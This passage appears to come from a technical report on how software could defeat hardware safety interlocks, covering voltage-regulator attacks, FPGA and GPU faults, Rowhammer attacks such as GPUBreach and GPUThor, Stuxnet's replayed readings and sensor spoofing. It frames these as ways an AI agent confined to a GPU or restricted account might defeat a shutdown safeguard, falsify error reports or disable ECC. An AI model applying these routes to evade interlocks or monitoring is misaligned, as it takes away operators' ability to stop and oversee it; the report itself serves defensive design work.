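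Destroying the processor with excess voltage also stops the software running on it, so this is a poor way for an agent to keep its own machine running. The excess voltage matters more for anything else powered by the same regulator. Designers of fail-safe circuits plan for lost power, but excess voltage is a different fault and needs its own analysis.

On a board made by ASRock, the researchers could not set the voltage precisely because they lacked documentation for its regulator. However, they could switch the regulator off using software running on the server, which crashed it. A remote restart left the server in an endless boot loop, and the remote administrator could not recover it without someone disconnecting and restoring the power by hand.

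Supermicro responded with cryptographically signed firmware for the management controller. Supermicro's *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023) lists the X11, X12, H11 and H12 product lines as affected. Chen and Oswald had tested one X12 board and judged it not directly vulnerable because it already verified firmware and filtered commands to the regulator. The advisory covers whole product lines, which may explain the difference. GCVE (2023), a public vulnerability record, includes a February 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation.

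Chen and Oswald doubted that signed firmware would be enough, because a later attack might reach the bus by another route. They considered the regulator's lack of a fixed voltage limit the fundamental fault. Their view gained some support when Eclypsium, a security company, reported flaws in MegaRAC, the leading brand of management-controller firmware, that let an attacker bypass the login and run code. Eclypsium lists over-voltage damage only as a potential consequence, which is weaker evidence than the two destroyed processors.

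The X11SSL-CF also had a simple physical remedy in two jumpers, small removable connectors that could disconnect the regulator from the management bus. Software cannot move a jumper. But the board came with both connected, and the manual did not mention them. Other boards that Chen and Oswald examined had no such jumpers.

### Disturbing a neighbour on the same chip

The attacks described so far all used commands that set a voltage or clock speed. Work on FPGAs has shown that an attacker may not need such a command. Cloud companies can divide one large FPGA between several customers, each of whom loads circuits into a separate region. The regions have no logical connection, but they share the chip's internal power supply network. If one customer's circuits suddenly draw a lot of current, the voltage drops for all of them.

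Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori showed in 2018 that one tenant could use this effect to cause faults in another tenant's encryption. Le Gonidec and colleagues describe how later researchers extended the method to chips that combine an FPGA with an ordinary processor. Circuits in the FPGA corrupted calculations on the processor, including encryption, and some researchers recovered secret keys. These faults were also more precisely timed than those caused through the processor's own voltage controls.

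One of these studies found that the processor sometimes skipped an instruction, which researchers had not seen when a processor undervolted itself. This matters for interlock design because a software safety check is a sequence of instructions, and a skipped check led to the Therac-25 accident at Yakima. However, the FPGA experiments were proofs of concept on processors running without an operating system, and none of those in the survey attacked a trusted execution environment.

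Locking the voltage controls alone would not stop this kind of attack, because the load causes the disturbance. One defence is to inspect each customer's design before loading it, much as antivirus software inspects a program. Inspection can reject legitimate designs that resemble an attack and can miss new kinds of attack. Another defence uses sensors on the chip to detect a falling voltage and disable the circuits responsible. Le Gonidec and colleagues report that these sensors can prevent a crash but not a wrong result, because a falling voltage produces wrong results before it causes a crash.

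### Undervolting on GPUs

The timing condition also applies to graphics processors (GPUs), which usually run large AI models. *Faults That Fortify* (August 2026) undervolts GPUs to make neural networks more robust against inputs designed to fool them. In its model, the probability of a fault grows exponentially as the voltage approaches the minimum for correct operation. The faults appear mainly as small arithmetic errors, like random noise. A neural network can tolerate mild noise, but stronger undervolting makes the calculations unstable and reduces accuracy.

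The study shows that a GPU can keep producing plausible output while its arithmetic is slightly wrong. Such errors may be harmless in an image classifier, which weighs thousands of numbers together, but an interlock often depends on a single comparison with a limit, where one wrong bit can reverse the answer. The study did not attack a safeguard or show that a program on a GPU could defeat one.

### Attacks that need a person with equipment

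Many voltage and clock attacks lie outside the threat model because they require someone to connect equipment to the machine. The clearest example is VoltPillager, a 2021 attack on SGX. It used wires attached to the lines that carry voltage requests from the processor to the regulator to send its own requests. This worked even with Intel's fix installed, because the fix applied only to requests from software. In the same year, Buhren and colleagues used hardware access to cause faults in the separate security processor in AMD's server chips.

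Liu and colleagues put the cost of tools for clock and voltage glitching at about $50 to $600, and list a Starlink terminal and the Nintendo Switch among the devices that people have attacked this way. They give an overall success rate of 1.4%, but also cite a study with randomised clock signals that reached 75% under the best conditions. We can infer little from these figures about what software can do, because they describe attacks by a person at a workbench.

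An attack that needs physical access can later become possible from software, though. VoltPillager needed wires to reach the voltage regulator, but two years later PMFault reached a regulator from software, through a second connection on server boards. The regulator would have accepted commands over either connection. A successful attack with equipment is therefore a good reason to look for a software path to the same component.

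Le Gonidec and colleagues note that an attacker can also use equipment to prepare, probing a purchased copy of the target before attacking the real one remotely. Under the threat model, an agent with no access to hardware could not probe a copy itself, but it could use other people's published results.

### Locks, limits and monitors

The simplest defence is to take the controls away from software. Le Gonidec and colleagues judge that this fully prevents attacks through the ordinary voltage and frequency controls, with no loss of speed. But it wastes energy, because manufacturers set voltages with a margin that most chips do not need. In one experiment that the survey describes, Juffinger and colleagues safely reduced that margin and improved efficiency by 11%, or by up to 20.8% with support from the software. Le Gonidec and colleagues therefore doubt that manufacturers will keep the controls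 locked in the long term. They also warn of undocumented ways to change the voltage, and PMFault had already used a route that Intel's lock did not cover.

Intel has since added undervolt protection, which stops software from lowering the voltage below a minimum while the computer is running. Intel's *What Is Undervolt Protection and How Does It Affect Overclocking* describes the feature, which is available from the twelfth generation of Core processors onward and is on by default. However, the minimum is set by the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and on some desktop models intended for overclocking the BIOS can switch the protection off. This suits owners who want to experiment, but it means that the safeguard against the machine's own software depends on who can change the BIOS settings.

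A limit that nobody can change would be stronger but is difficult to choose. Tang and colleagues point out that engineers learn a chip's true limits only by testing it after manufacture, when the regulator's design is already complete. The limits differ between chips cut from the same wafer, and they shift with temperature and age. Manufacturers also use one regulator for many products. The power chip in the Nexus 6, for example, was also in Samsung's Galaxy Note 4. A fixed limit therefore needs a wide margin, which again uses more energy.

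These objections apply mostly to the lower limit, which depends on the clock speed. An upper limit that prevents permanent damage should be easier to set, because a voltage far above the specified range is dangerous at any speed. Chen and Oswald wanted this upper limit wired into the regulator.

Researchers have tried more flexible limits. In one design, a program in the operating system repeatedly checks the voltage and speed, reducing performance by 0.28% on average. An attacker who controls the operating system can remove the program, although attestation would reveal the removal. Le Gonidec and colleagues add that a fault might occur between two checks. Another design gives each processor core a small separate coprocessor, which blocks voltage requests that it predicts to be unsafe. This is much harder to tamper with, but it needs new hardware. Its limit also adjusts over time, so anyone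 assessing it as an interlock would need to know exactly what can change that limit.

Other defences try to catch faults when they happen. A program can repeat a calculation and compare the answers. Doing this for one encryption method added about 34% to the running time, but the researchers did not test it against a real voltage attack. Another method inserts instructions that reveal undervolting. It stopped 99% of the faults in tests and added about 148% to the running time.

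Circuits in the processor can do similar work. *Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks in Processors* (Boulifa, Di Natale and Maistri, 2025) compares a dozen such designs. The most demanding added up to 55% to the circuit area or up to 63% to the running time, while others added much less. Increases that large are a serious drawback in a general-purpose processor, but they would be easier to accept in a small interlock chip that does very little computing.

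The usefulness of a late warning depends on how quickly the fault causes harm. If a fault has already exposed a secret key, stopping the processor does not make the key secret again. But an industrial machine may take seconds to become dangerous after a wrong calculation, so a monitor that trips soon after the fault could still prevent harm. Designers have to compare the monitor's delay with the time their particular hazard takes to develop, because the encryption experiments do not show whether the monitor would be fast enough.

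### Separate supplies and clocks

Tang et al. and Le Gonidec et al. both considered giving trusted code its own regulators and saw serious difficulties. Trusted and untrusted programs take turns on the same core, so the hardware would have to switch supplies each time, and extra regulators are expensive. Reserving a whole core for trusted programs would be simpler, but Le Gonidec et al. object that this amounts to adding a separate security processor, whereas the purpose of a trusted execution environment is to share the fast main processor. As of 2024, they knew of no public demonstration of separate regulators.

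That objection applies only weakly to an interlock. A circuit that compares a pressure with a limit does not need a fast processor, and its designers usually want it to be separate anyway. If the circuit has its own clock and regulated supply, the main processor's settings do not affect its timing condition. It can also run slowly, and the long clock period leaves a large margin for error.

A plain relay contact has no clock or registers, so the timing condition does not apply to it. Its coil still needs enough current, but in a de-energise-to-trip circuit a loss of current only stops the machine. Every fault in the experiments on phones, Intel processors and FPGAs was in digital logic that shared a chip or a supply with the attacker's code. The experiments did not test relays or circuits with an independent supply, so they do not show that these devices are safe, although the physics gives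 good reason to expect that the same attacks would not cause faults in them.

An independent interlock also needs a power supply that the main computer cannot control. An interlock with its own regulator may still be exposed if that regulator accepts commands from a bus that the main computer can reach. On the Supermicro board, the regulator was a separate chip that ran none of the processor's software. Chen and Oswald found the weakness by tracing what else was connected to the regulator.

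## Faults caused by disturbing memory

An interlock with its own clock and power supply may still keep its limits or its program in memory it shares with the main computer. Processors normally prevent one program from writing to another program's memory. With Rowhammer, a program gets around this protection by accessing its own memory so often that bits stored nearby flip. Researchers have taken over ordinary computers this way for about a decade, and since 2025 they have extended the method to GPUs.

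### Why stored bits flip

Most computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) for main memory. DRAM stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell containing a tiny capacitor, and the cells form a grid of rows and columns. The charge leaks, so a circuit called the memory controller must refresh every row many times a second to restore the charge in each cell to its proper level.

Reading anything from a row activates the whole row, and each activation slightly increases charge leakage in the rows beside it. In ordinary use, the next refresh restores the charge long before any bit changes. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite bit. The next refresh then restores the wrong value at full strength.

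Kim and colleagues described this effect in 2014 in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. Engineers first considered it a reliability problem, and security researchers later used it to gain control of computers, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*. The effect has also become easier to cause. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older generation of main memory, to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in a low-power type. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) attributes this to denser chips, which have smaller capacitors and rows closer together.

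The physics is still partly unsettled. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that existing models of the process inside the cells do not explain all the main experimental observations, and proposes updated ones. Without a complete model, a manufacturer can hardly calculate that a chip is immune, so it has to rely on tests that cover only the kinds of access someone thought to try.

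An attacker can flip bits only in certain weak memory cells, and a flip is useful only if the cell holds something important. Attacks therefore take time to prepare, and a chip with very few weak cells may have none that the attacker can use.

### Extra refreshes and error-correcting codes

Memory makers have mainly relied on extra refreshes and error-correcting codes (ECC). The usual form of extra refresh, target row refresh, tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before any bits flip. However, it can track only a limited number of rows at once, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to evade this tracking. Refreshing all the memory more often requires no tracking but slows the computer.

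ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can repair or detect a limited number of flips. The common kind corrects one flipped bit and detects two. For a small example, suppose an interlock stores a single bit, where 0 means stop and 1 means run, and the memory keeps four copies of it. Stop is then 0000 and run is 1111. The interlock has stored "stop", and some of the bits flip:

| Flipped bits | Memory now holds | What the code does | Result |
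|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0000 | Nothing | Stop |
| One | 0001 | Changes the odd bit back | Stop |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error it cannot correct | Depends on how the machine responds |
| Three | 0111 | Changes the last 0 to 1 | Run |

Two flips leave the word equally far from 0000 and 1111, so either could have been the original. Three flips turn 0000 into a word one bit away from 1111, so the code flips the last correct bit too and records a successful repair. Practical codes protect many data bits together and need far fewer extra bits, but they have the same limits.

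Such codes work well against occasional random faults, which seldom hit the same small group of bits three times. But an attacker can look for a place where several weak cells lie close together. Google points out that current ECC schemes were not designed for security, and concludes that they cannot reliably detect the errors an attacker causes.

### GPUHammer and GPUBreach

GPUs have their own memory. Graphics and workstation cards mostly use GDDR, a type of DRAM made for graphics, and large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the memory chips in layers. Before GPUHammer, nobody had published a Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU. Such an attack looked difficult because GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's main memory, refreshes more often and has an undocumented layout.

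Lin and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, tested three NVIDIA GPUs with error correction (ECC) switched off: an RTX A6000 workstation card and a laptop RTX 3080, both with GDDR6 memory, and an A100 in a cloud data centre, with HBM2e memory. They tested four banks, which are separate blocks of memory, on each GPU for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on the A6000, with at least one in every bank, and none on the RTX 3080 or the A100. Six flips changed a 0 to a 1 and two changed a 1 to a 0, so storing "run" as one value rather than the other would not reliably protect an interlock.

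There were only eight flips in half a gigabyte of memory, but one was enough to ruin a neural network. The researchers used four of the flips to alter the weights of five image-recognition models, which stored each weight as a 16-bit number. Two of the four hit the bit that most affects a number's size. In the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, these two flips reduced average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit minor digits and changed almost nothing. A model that tolerates mild noise from an undervolted GPU may still fail completely when a single weight becomes enormous.

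NVIDIA responded in a July 2025 security notice that the researchers themselves had shown that ECC mitigates the problem (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC can correct. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA advised users to make sure ECC was on across seven product families, from Volta to Blackwell.

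ECC slows these cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory, so some owners leave it off. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues report that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. Their attack, on an A6000 with ECC off, did much more than damage a model.

The attack targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the part of physical memory that each program may use. These tables keep programs out of each other's memory, but they are themselves stored as ordinary data in the GPU's memory. A program with no special privileges could corrupt them and then read and change everything in that memory. The researchers took secret encryption keys from another program. They also altered a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematical libraries, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero without changing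 the models' weights.

The attackers then moved from the GPU to its host computer and gained root access there. The host's IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on. But the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some memory that NVIDIA's driver also reads, and the driver used the data there without checking it. By corrupting that data, the attackers made the driver, which runs with high privileges, carry out the rest of the attack.

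Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. Both also gained control of the host, but only with the IOMMU off. ECC would have stopped all of these attacks, because the bit flips were too sparse for two or three to fall within the same protected group of bits.

### GPUThor and the failure of ECC

This defence lasted until August 2026, when the Toronto group released GPUThor. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues describe a much more efficient way of disturbing GPU memory. They tested four banks on each of four NVIDIA workstation cards, all from the generation called Ampere and all with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, the cards produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Blacksmith, a leading attack on processors' DDR4 memory, had reached about 550,000. The paper compares the published rates:

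| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

At these rates, some flips fall close together. NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, but the researchers inferred that it corrects one flip and detects two in each 16-byte group of data. Across the four cards, they found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. The A5000 had 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three.

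The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider didn't let customers turn ECC on. The paper therefore demonstrates root access with ECC enabled on the A6000 alone, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports it on all four cards.

In four banks of the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the code detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. The missed error followed the pattern of the four-copy example. Three bits had flipped, and the code flipped a fourth and treated the result as correct. This one error was enough to gain root access to the host, even with the IOMMU on.

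After detecting an error, the GPU shuts down every program running on it and needs a reset. This response isn't fail-safe, because the shutdown comes a small fraction of a second late and programs on the GPU can still use the corrupted data in the meantime. With the IOMMU off, Lin and colleagues gained root access to the host within that gap. The Therac-25's automatic shutoff was also too slow. A memory error detector used in an interlock has to block the bad value before any other part can act on it.

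ECC still made the attack much harder. The whole attack took about a minute on each card with ECC off, but with ECC on, the A6000 needed about four days of preparation before an attack that took less than two minutes. A four-day delay may be plenty if someone is watching for errors, but it gives little protection on a machine that runs unattended for months.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the GPU has an easier task. The A6000 had a detected error about once an hour, and each one made it unusable until it was reset. If a machine is safe when off, these stoppages are only a nuisance. But if a safety program runs on the same GPU as the software it monitors, an error stops both. The equipment they control then has to stop when it no longer receives a signal from the safety program.

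### Memory that showed no flips

GPUThor produced no flips on any of the other GPUs the researchers rented, including the A30 (HBM2), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) and several GDDR6 cards from Ada, the generation after Ampere. An A10 and a mobile RTX 3080 showed none either, although both are from the same generation as the vulnerable cards. The type of memory alone therefore does not determine whether a GPU is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues suggest that these GPUs may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all.

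HBM matters most for large AI models because the biggest data-centre GPUs use it. Neither the A100 in the GPUHammer tests nor the A30 in the GPUThor tests showed a bit flip. However, Lin and colleagues cite other researchers who flipped bits in HBM2 chips in the laboratory after about 20,000 activations, using special test equipment. HBM2 cells can therefore be disturbed, and the GPUs may have shown no flips because of the memory's defences or because it is difficult to reach a high enough activation rate from software. Neither set of tests included GPUs with the newer HBM3. HBM3 has additional error correction inside the memory chips, but so does DDR5, where it has not been enough.

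NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, identifies it as Security Notice 5873 and says that GPUThor has no entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* says that NVIDIA still recommends ECC, along with IOMMU isolation, monitoring of memory errors and limits on untrusted programs. The Hacker News reports that the researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers.

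This advice is sensible for a company that wants to keep strangers' programs from taking over its computers, but most of it does little against an agent that already controls the machine's software. That agent is itself the untrusted program, and it can ignore or falsify the error reports. ECC is also a setting on these cards, so an agent with the necessary rights might be able to turn it off instead of defeating it. Lin and colleagues note that Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers turn ECC off.

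Error monitoring is more useful if the reports go to a separate computer. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* notes that searching for bit flips that can get past ECC causes errors that the system can detect. The A6000 figures, 94 detected errors for one silent error, support this. But the GPU produces the reports and its host collects them, so the separate computer also needs a way to check that nobody has altered them before they arrive. Lin and colleagues add that the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

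### Phoenix and DDR5 memory

DDR5, the main memory in most current computers, at first resisted Rowhammer better than DDR4 did. *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit flips in language models, notes that ZenHammer, the first attack to flip bits in DDR5, worked on only one of ten modules. In *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues attribute the improvement to more sophisticated target row refresh, which has far fewer blind spots than the DDR4 version.

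Phoenix got past those defences. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google worked out how the refresh scheme operates and flipped bits on all 15 modules they tested, which SK Hynix had made between 2021 and 2024. On an ordinary desktop computer with default settings, they gained root access in as little as 109 seconds. DDR5 chips contain their own error correction, but the ETH group told The Hacker News (2025) that it does not stop Rowhammer. Because all the modules came from SK Hynix, the results may not apply to other manufacturers' memory.

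SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but reduced performance by 8.4%. AMD had already recommended ECC memory and faster refreshes against earlier attacks. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, a Russian news article by Antipov (2026), reports that in October 2026 AMD went further by making a more cautious refresh mode the default in new BIOS versions for many Ryzen boards. Antipov knew of no confirmed Rowhammer attack outside research. The new mode may make some computers with finely tuned memory unstable.

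Owners can remove the new refresh mode's added protection by restoring the old mode in the BIOS. Intel's undervolt protection has the same weakness.

A more thorough remedy is to count the activations of every row. Memory makers have agreed on a standard for this, called per-row activation counting, under which the memory alerts the rest of the system when any row's count exceeds a threshold. Google, which helped develop the standard, considers it a reliable way to deal with Rowhammer. Google said that upcoming versions of DDR5 and of low-power memory would support the standard, but that DDR5 systems then in use did not.

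### Interlocks that depend on shared memory

Even if a computer cannot write to the memory that holds an interlock's limit or permission, it may be able to disturb that memory through Rowhammer, by accessing adjacent rows. A check of the interlock therefore needs to cover both possibilities. Page tables and access permissions are also data in memory, so a barrier that consists only of such data can fail even if every program that manages it is correct.

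All the GPU attacks start with an unprivileged program, and all except GPUHammer end with control of the GPU or its host. An agent that already controls all the software gains nothing from root access. The attacks matter more for an agent that its operators have confined to a GPU or a restricted account while the safeguard runs in the host's software. GPUBreach and GPUThor show that an unprivileged program can sometimes take over the host, including any interlock that exists only as host software.

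They also matter for safeguards that share the computer's memory but are supposed to withstand a hostile operating system. One example is a hypervisor, the software that runs and separates virtual machines. None of these GPU and DDR5 studies attacked an interlock of this kind. But Google considers Rowhammer protection necessary to keep cloud customers isolated from each other, and a hypervisor that enforces a shutdown limit would need at least as much protection.

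Designers can make shared memory safer by adding an integrity check that an attacker cannot pass by chance. Intel's SGX had such a check, which stopped Rowhammer but not Plundervolt. Encryption alone is much weaker because it hides the data but does not reveal that someone has changed it. Google judges it of no real value against Rowhammer without an integrity check.

The choice of stored values also helps. If a single bit means run or stop, one uncorrected flip can start the machine. But if "run" is one particular pattern of 64 bits and every other pattern means stop, a few random flips will almost certainly leave the machine stopped. This makes errors in the stored permission less dangerous, but it does not protect the program that reads the pattern, which may be in the same memory.

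Keeping the interlock's data out of shared memory is simpler. Every flip in these experiments occurred in DRAM that the attacker's program could also use. A relay, or fixed logic like the circuit that disconnects a MacBook's microphone, stores nothing there, and none of the studies shows any effect on such a circuit. Many small control chips use static memory, which holds each bit in a loop of transistors instead of a leaking capacitor, so Rowhammer's mechanism is absent. A guard processor with its own memory can also keep its data out of shared memory.

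However, a separate memory protects only what is in it. If the interlock regularly reads a temperature or a status message from memory that the main computer can use, the agent can change that value by Rowhammer or, more often, by writing to it directly. The NVIDIA driver in GPUBreach ran on a different processor from the attacker's code, and the IOMMU protected most of its memory. The driver still failed because it accepted data from the GPU without checking it.

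## False sensor readings

Even an interlock with its own memory, clock and power supply relies on a measurement to determine whether the machine is safe. If the measurement is wrong, a working interlock can still let the machine run into danger. This happened by accident at Tyler, when the Therac-25's radiation detectors saturated. Software can also cause a false reading by altering the data or changing conditions at the sensor.

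### From the physical quantity to the screen

A pressure reading in a factory goes through several steps before anyone acts on it. A thin diaphragm bends under the pressure and produces a small voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes rapid noise, and a converter turns the result into a number. Calibration corrects the number for the sensor's known errors. An industrial controller, the small computer that operates the valves and motors, then stores the number, compares it with a limit and sends it to the operators' screens. Software may be able to interfere at every step:

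| Step | How the reading could become false |
|---|---|
| Physical quantity | A valve, motor or fan changes conditions at the sensor |
| Sensing element | Sound or vibration shakes it |
| Wiring and amplifier | Radio interference adds a false voltage |
| Sensor firmware | Altered firmware reports a different number |
| Calibration | Altered corrections turn a dangerous value into a normal one |
| Controller memory | A program overwrites the stored number |
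| Screen | A program displays a different number |

A change early in this sequence affects more of the system than a late one. A false number on the screen affects only the operators, but one in the controller's memory also affects the control program. If the sensing element gives a false signal, every device that uses the sensor receives it, including any interlock that does. Even the sensor's firmware is a realistic target. *Miniaturization* (2014), the abstract of a talk at the ZeroNights security conference, describes fitting attack code into the small processor inside a pressure sensor.

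### Stuxnet and the replayed readings

Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, studied its code alongside footage of the plant from Iranian television. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The earlier one raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and the later one changed the speed of their rotors.

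Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges broke down so often that Iran built a protection system to keep each cascade running when some failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it from the pipes. Isolating several centrifuges in the same part of the cascade could raise the gas pressure there, so another valve released the excess. Siemens controllers operated the isolation valves and collected the sensor readings, so the protection program and the operators' screens depended on the same controllers.

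The malware inserted itself on the controller between the protection program and the electrical signals. At first it passed every signal through unchanged. Before an attack it recorded less than half a minute of normal readings. It then closed valves so that gas kept entering the cascade but could not leave, and replayed the recording in a loop. The protection program kept running, but it received the old readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The plant would have looked normal to operators, and software alarms that relied on those readings would not have gone off.

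The valves that released excess gas should have been harder to defeat because each had a separate pressure controller with its own limit. Langner believes the malware got past these controllers by changing the calibration. For example, a sensor might produce 1 volt at normal pressure and 3 volts at three times normal pressure. If the calibration were changed so that every voltage counted as normal pressure, the valve would stay shut however high the pressure rose, even with its limit unchanged. The iSight camera light had a similar weakness.

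### How much is known about Stuxnet

The replay is well documented because researchers found it in the code. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security company Symantec, describes the recording routine in samples where the pressure attack was unfinished and could not run. Symantec later identified an older version, submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the attack was complete in this version.

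Langner assumes that the calibration was altered, partly because the attack needed some way to keep the release valves shut. McDonald and colleagues do not mention an altered calibration in their account of the same code. The two analyses also differ on the attack's purpose. McDonald and colleagues write that the attackers expected the pressure to reach five times its normal level, enough to do significant damage and perhaps turn the gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers meant to wear the rotors out gradually, since the code monitored the centrifuges closely and the sudden loss of hundreds would have exposed the operation.

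Nobody has established publicly whether the pressure attack worked. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear. Langner adds that no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The code is therefore good evidence that someone built a way to keep a protection system from detecting current conditions by feeding it its own past readings, but not that the method damaged a centrifuge.

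Many accounts say that Stuxnet also replayed readings while it changed the rotor speeds. Langner calls this claim the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In that attack the malware instead suspended the normal control program, as the Symantec dossier also reports. The suspended program stopped updating the stored speeds, so any screen that displayed them would have shown the values from before the attack. Those values would have looked right because the rotors normally turn at a constant speed. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

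The malware left the cascade protection system alone during the speed attack. Langner expects that the system would have isolated any centrifuge whose rotor cracked, which could limit the consequences of a failure. But the system responded to vibration and pressure, not speed, so it would not have stopped the rotors from running too fast.

### A separate sensor for the interlock

The most direct defence against replayed readings is to give the interlock its own sensor and wire it to nothing else. A program that overwrites the main controller's memory can still mislead the operators and the process controls, but the interlock receives the real signal and trips.

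The separation has to include the sensor's settings. If Langner is right, the pressure controllers at Natanz failed because a data link let the main controller recalibrate them. A simple pressure switch avoids this problem because a spring sets the pressure at which its contact opens, so there is no calibration table to overwrite. If the separate sensor sends its signal to a safety controller, that controller also has to be out of the malware's reach. In the Triton attack, the malware could reach the safety controller.

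A separate sensor can also fail without anyone noticing, because nobody uses its readings from day to day. Engineers can find such failures by comparing its readings with the process sensor's, but the connection for this should carry data only out of the interlock, or software could use it to tamper with the interlock. If an interlock trips while every screen in the control room looks normal, the staff may well conclude that its sensor is broken and bypass the interlock. A gauge connected directly to the process would let them check the sensor's reading.

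Even complete electrical separation protects only the later steps in the table, so it does nothing about a false signal that starts in the sensor or its wiring.

### Radio interference and medical implants

Any wire can act as an antenna, and a radio signal produces a small voltage in it. This voltage is usually too small to affect a digital circuit. A chip that runs on 2 volts might read anything above 1 volt as a 1, far more than the few thousandths of a volt a radio signal might add. But the heart's electrical signal is only about a thousandth of a volt at the skin, and an amplifier enlarges a false signal of that size along with the real one.

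In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues tested false heartbeat signals on three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. These devices sense the heartbeat through wires and send a pulse when they detect no beat. In open air, a false signal stopped all four from pacing, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One defibrillator also detected a dangerous heart rhythm that did not exist and delivered a shock.

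The attack was much weaker in conditions closer to those inside the human body. The researchers could not stop any of the four devices from pacing when the device and its leads were fully submerged in salt water. With only the tips of the leads in the water, the attack worked on both devices they tried, from 3 and 5 centimetres away. In an artificial human body it worked from up to 8 centimetres away, though they ran only two trials. These distances suggest that a stranger across a room posed little danger to a patient with one of these implants.

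Microphones were easier targets because many had no suitable filter. From a metre or two away, Foo Kune and colleagues inserted speech and music into the signal from a Bluetooth headset and a webcam. They also reproduced telephone keypad tones to enter a card number into a bank's automated phone service.

Shielding and filtering weakened the false signals without eliminating them. A filter blocks frequencies that the sensor does not need, so it cannot remove a false signal at the same frequencies as the real one. The researchers therefore proposed a test for implants that relies on heart tissue being unable to respond again immediately after a beat. The implant sends a pulse and checks for signals that real tissue could not have produced. A recording of earlier heartbeats would probably fail this test, because it would not change in response to the pulse. The test is possible only where the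 device can safely act on what it measures and the expected response is known.

All the transmitters in *Ghost Talk* were outside the target device. An agent without an external transmitter would need some part of its own machine to produce a strong enough signal near the sensor, which *Ghost Talk* did not test.

### Sound and accelerometers

An accelerometer measures changes in motion. The common type in phones contains a tiny weight on springs, and the sensor works out the acceleration from how far the weight moves. Sound can move the weight too, especially at the frequency at which the springs naturally vibrate. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), modelled the reading as a sum:

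measured acceleration = true acceleration + A × acceleration caused by the sound

A depends on the frequency and reaches its maximum of 1 at the springs' natural frequency.

Since the weight swings equally in both directions, the false part of the signal should average out to zero, and a good filter should remove it. The researchers found two weaknesses that prevented this. The first was in the converter, which measures the signal at regular intervals. If every measurement falls at the same point in the vibration, a rapid swing looks like a steady acceleration. The second was in the amplifier, which cuts off signals beyond its range. In an invented example, the signal swings between +10 and −10, but the amplifier cannot go above +6. The average is then below zero, so the filter removes the vibration but leaves a constant false reading.

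Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. The sampling weakness affected 15 of them and let the researchers control the reading for one second to tens of seconds. The amplifier weakness affected 13 and let them control it indefinitely. To demonstrate this, they made the output of several sensors trace the word "WALNUT" on a graph. They also used a $5 loudspeaker to add 2,100 steps to a motionless Fitbit in about 40 minutes, enough to earn 21 points in a rewards scheme.

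The US Department of Homeland Security issued a public alert about the findings. IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* notes that accelerometers also trigger car airbags, but the experiments did not include an airbag. A safety system with better filters or more than one sensor might respond differently.

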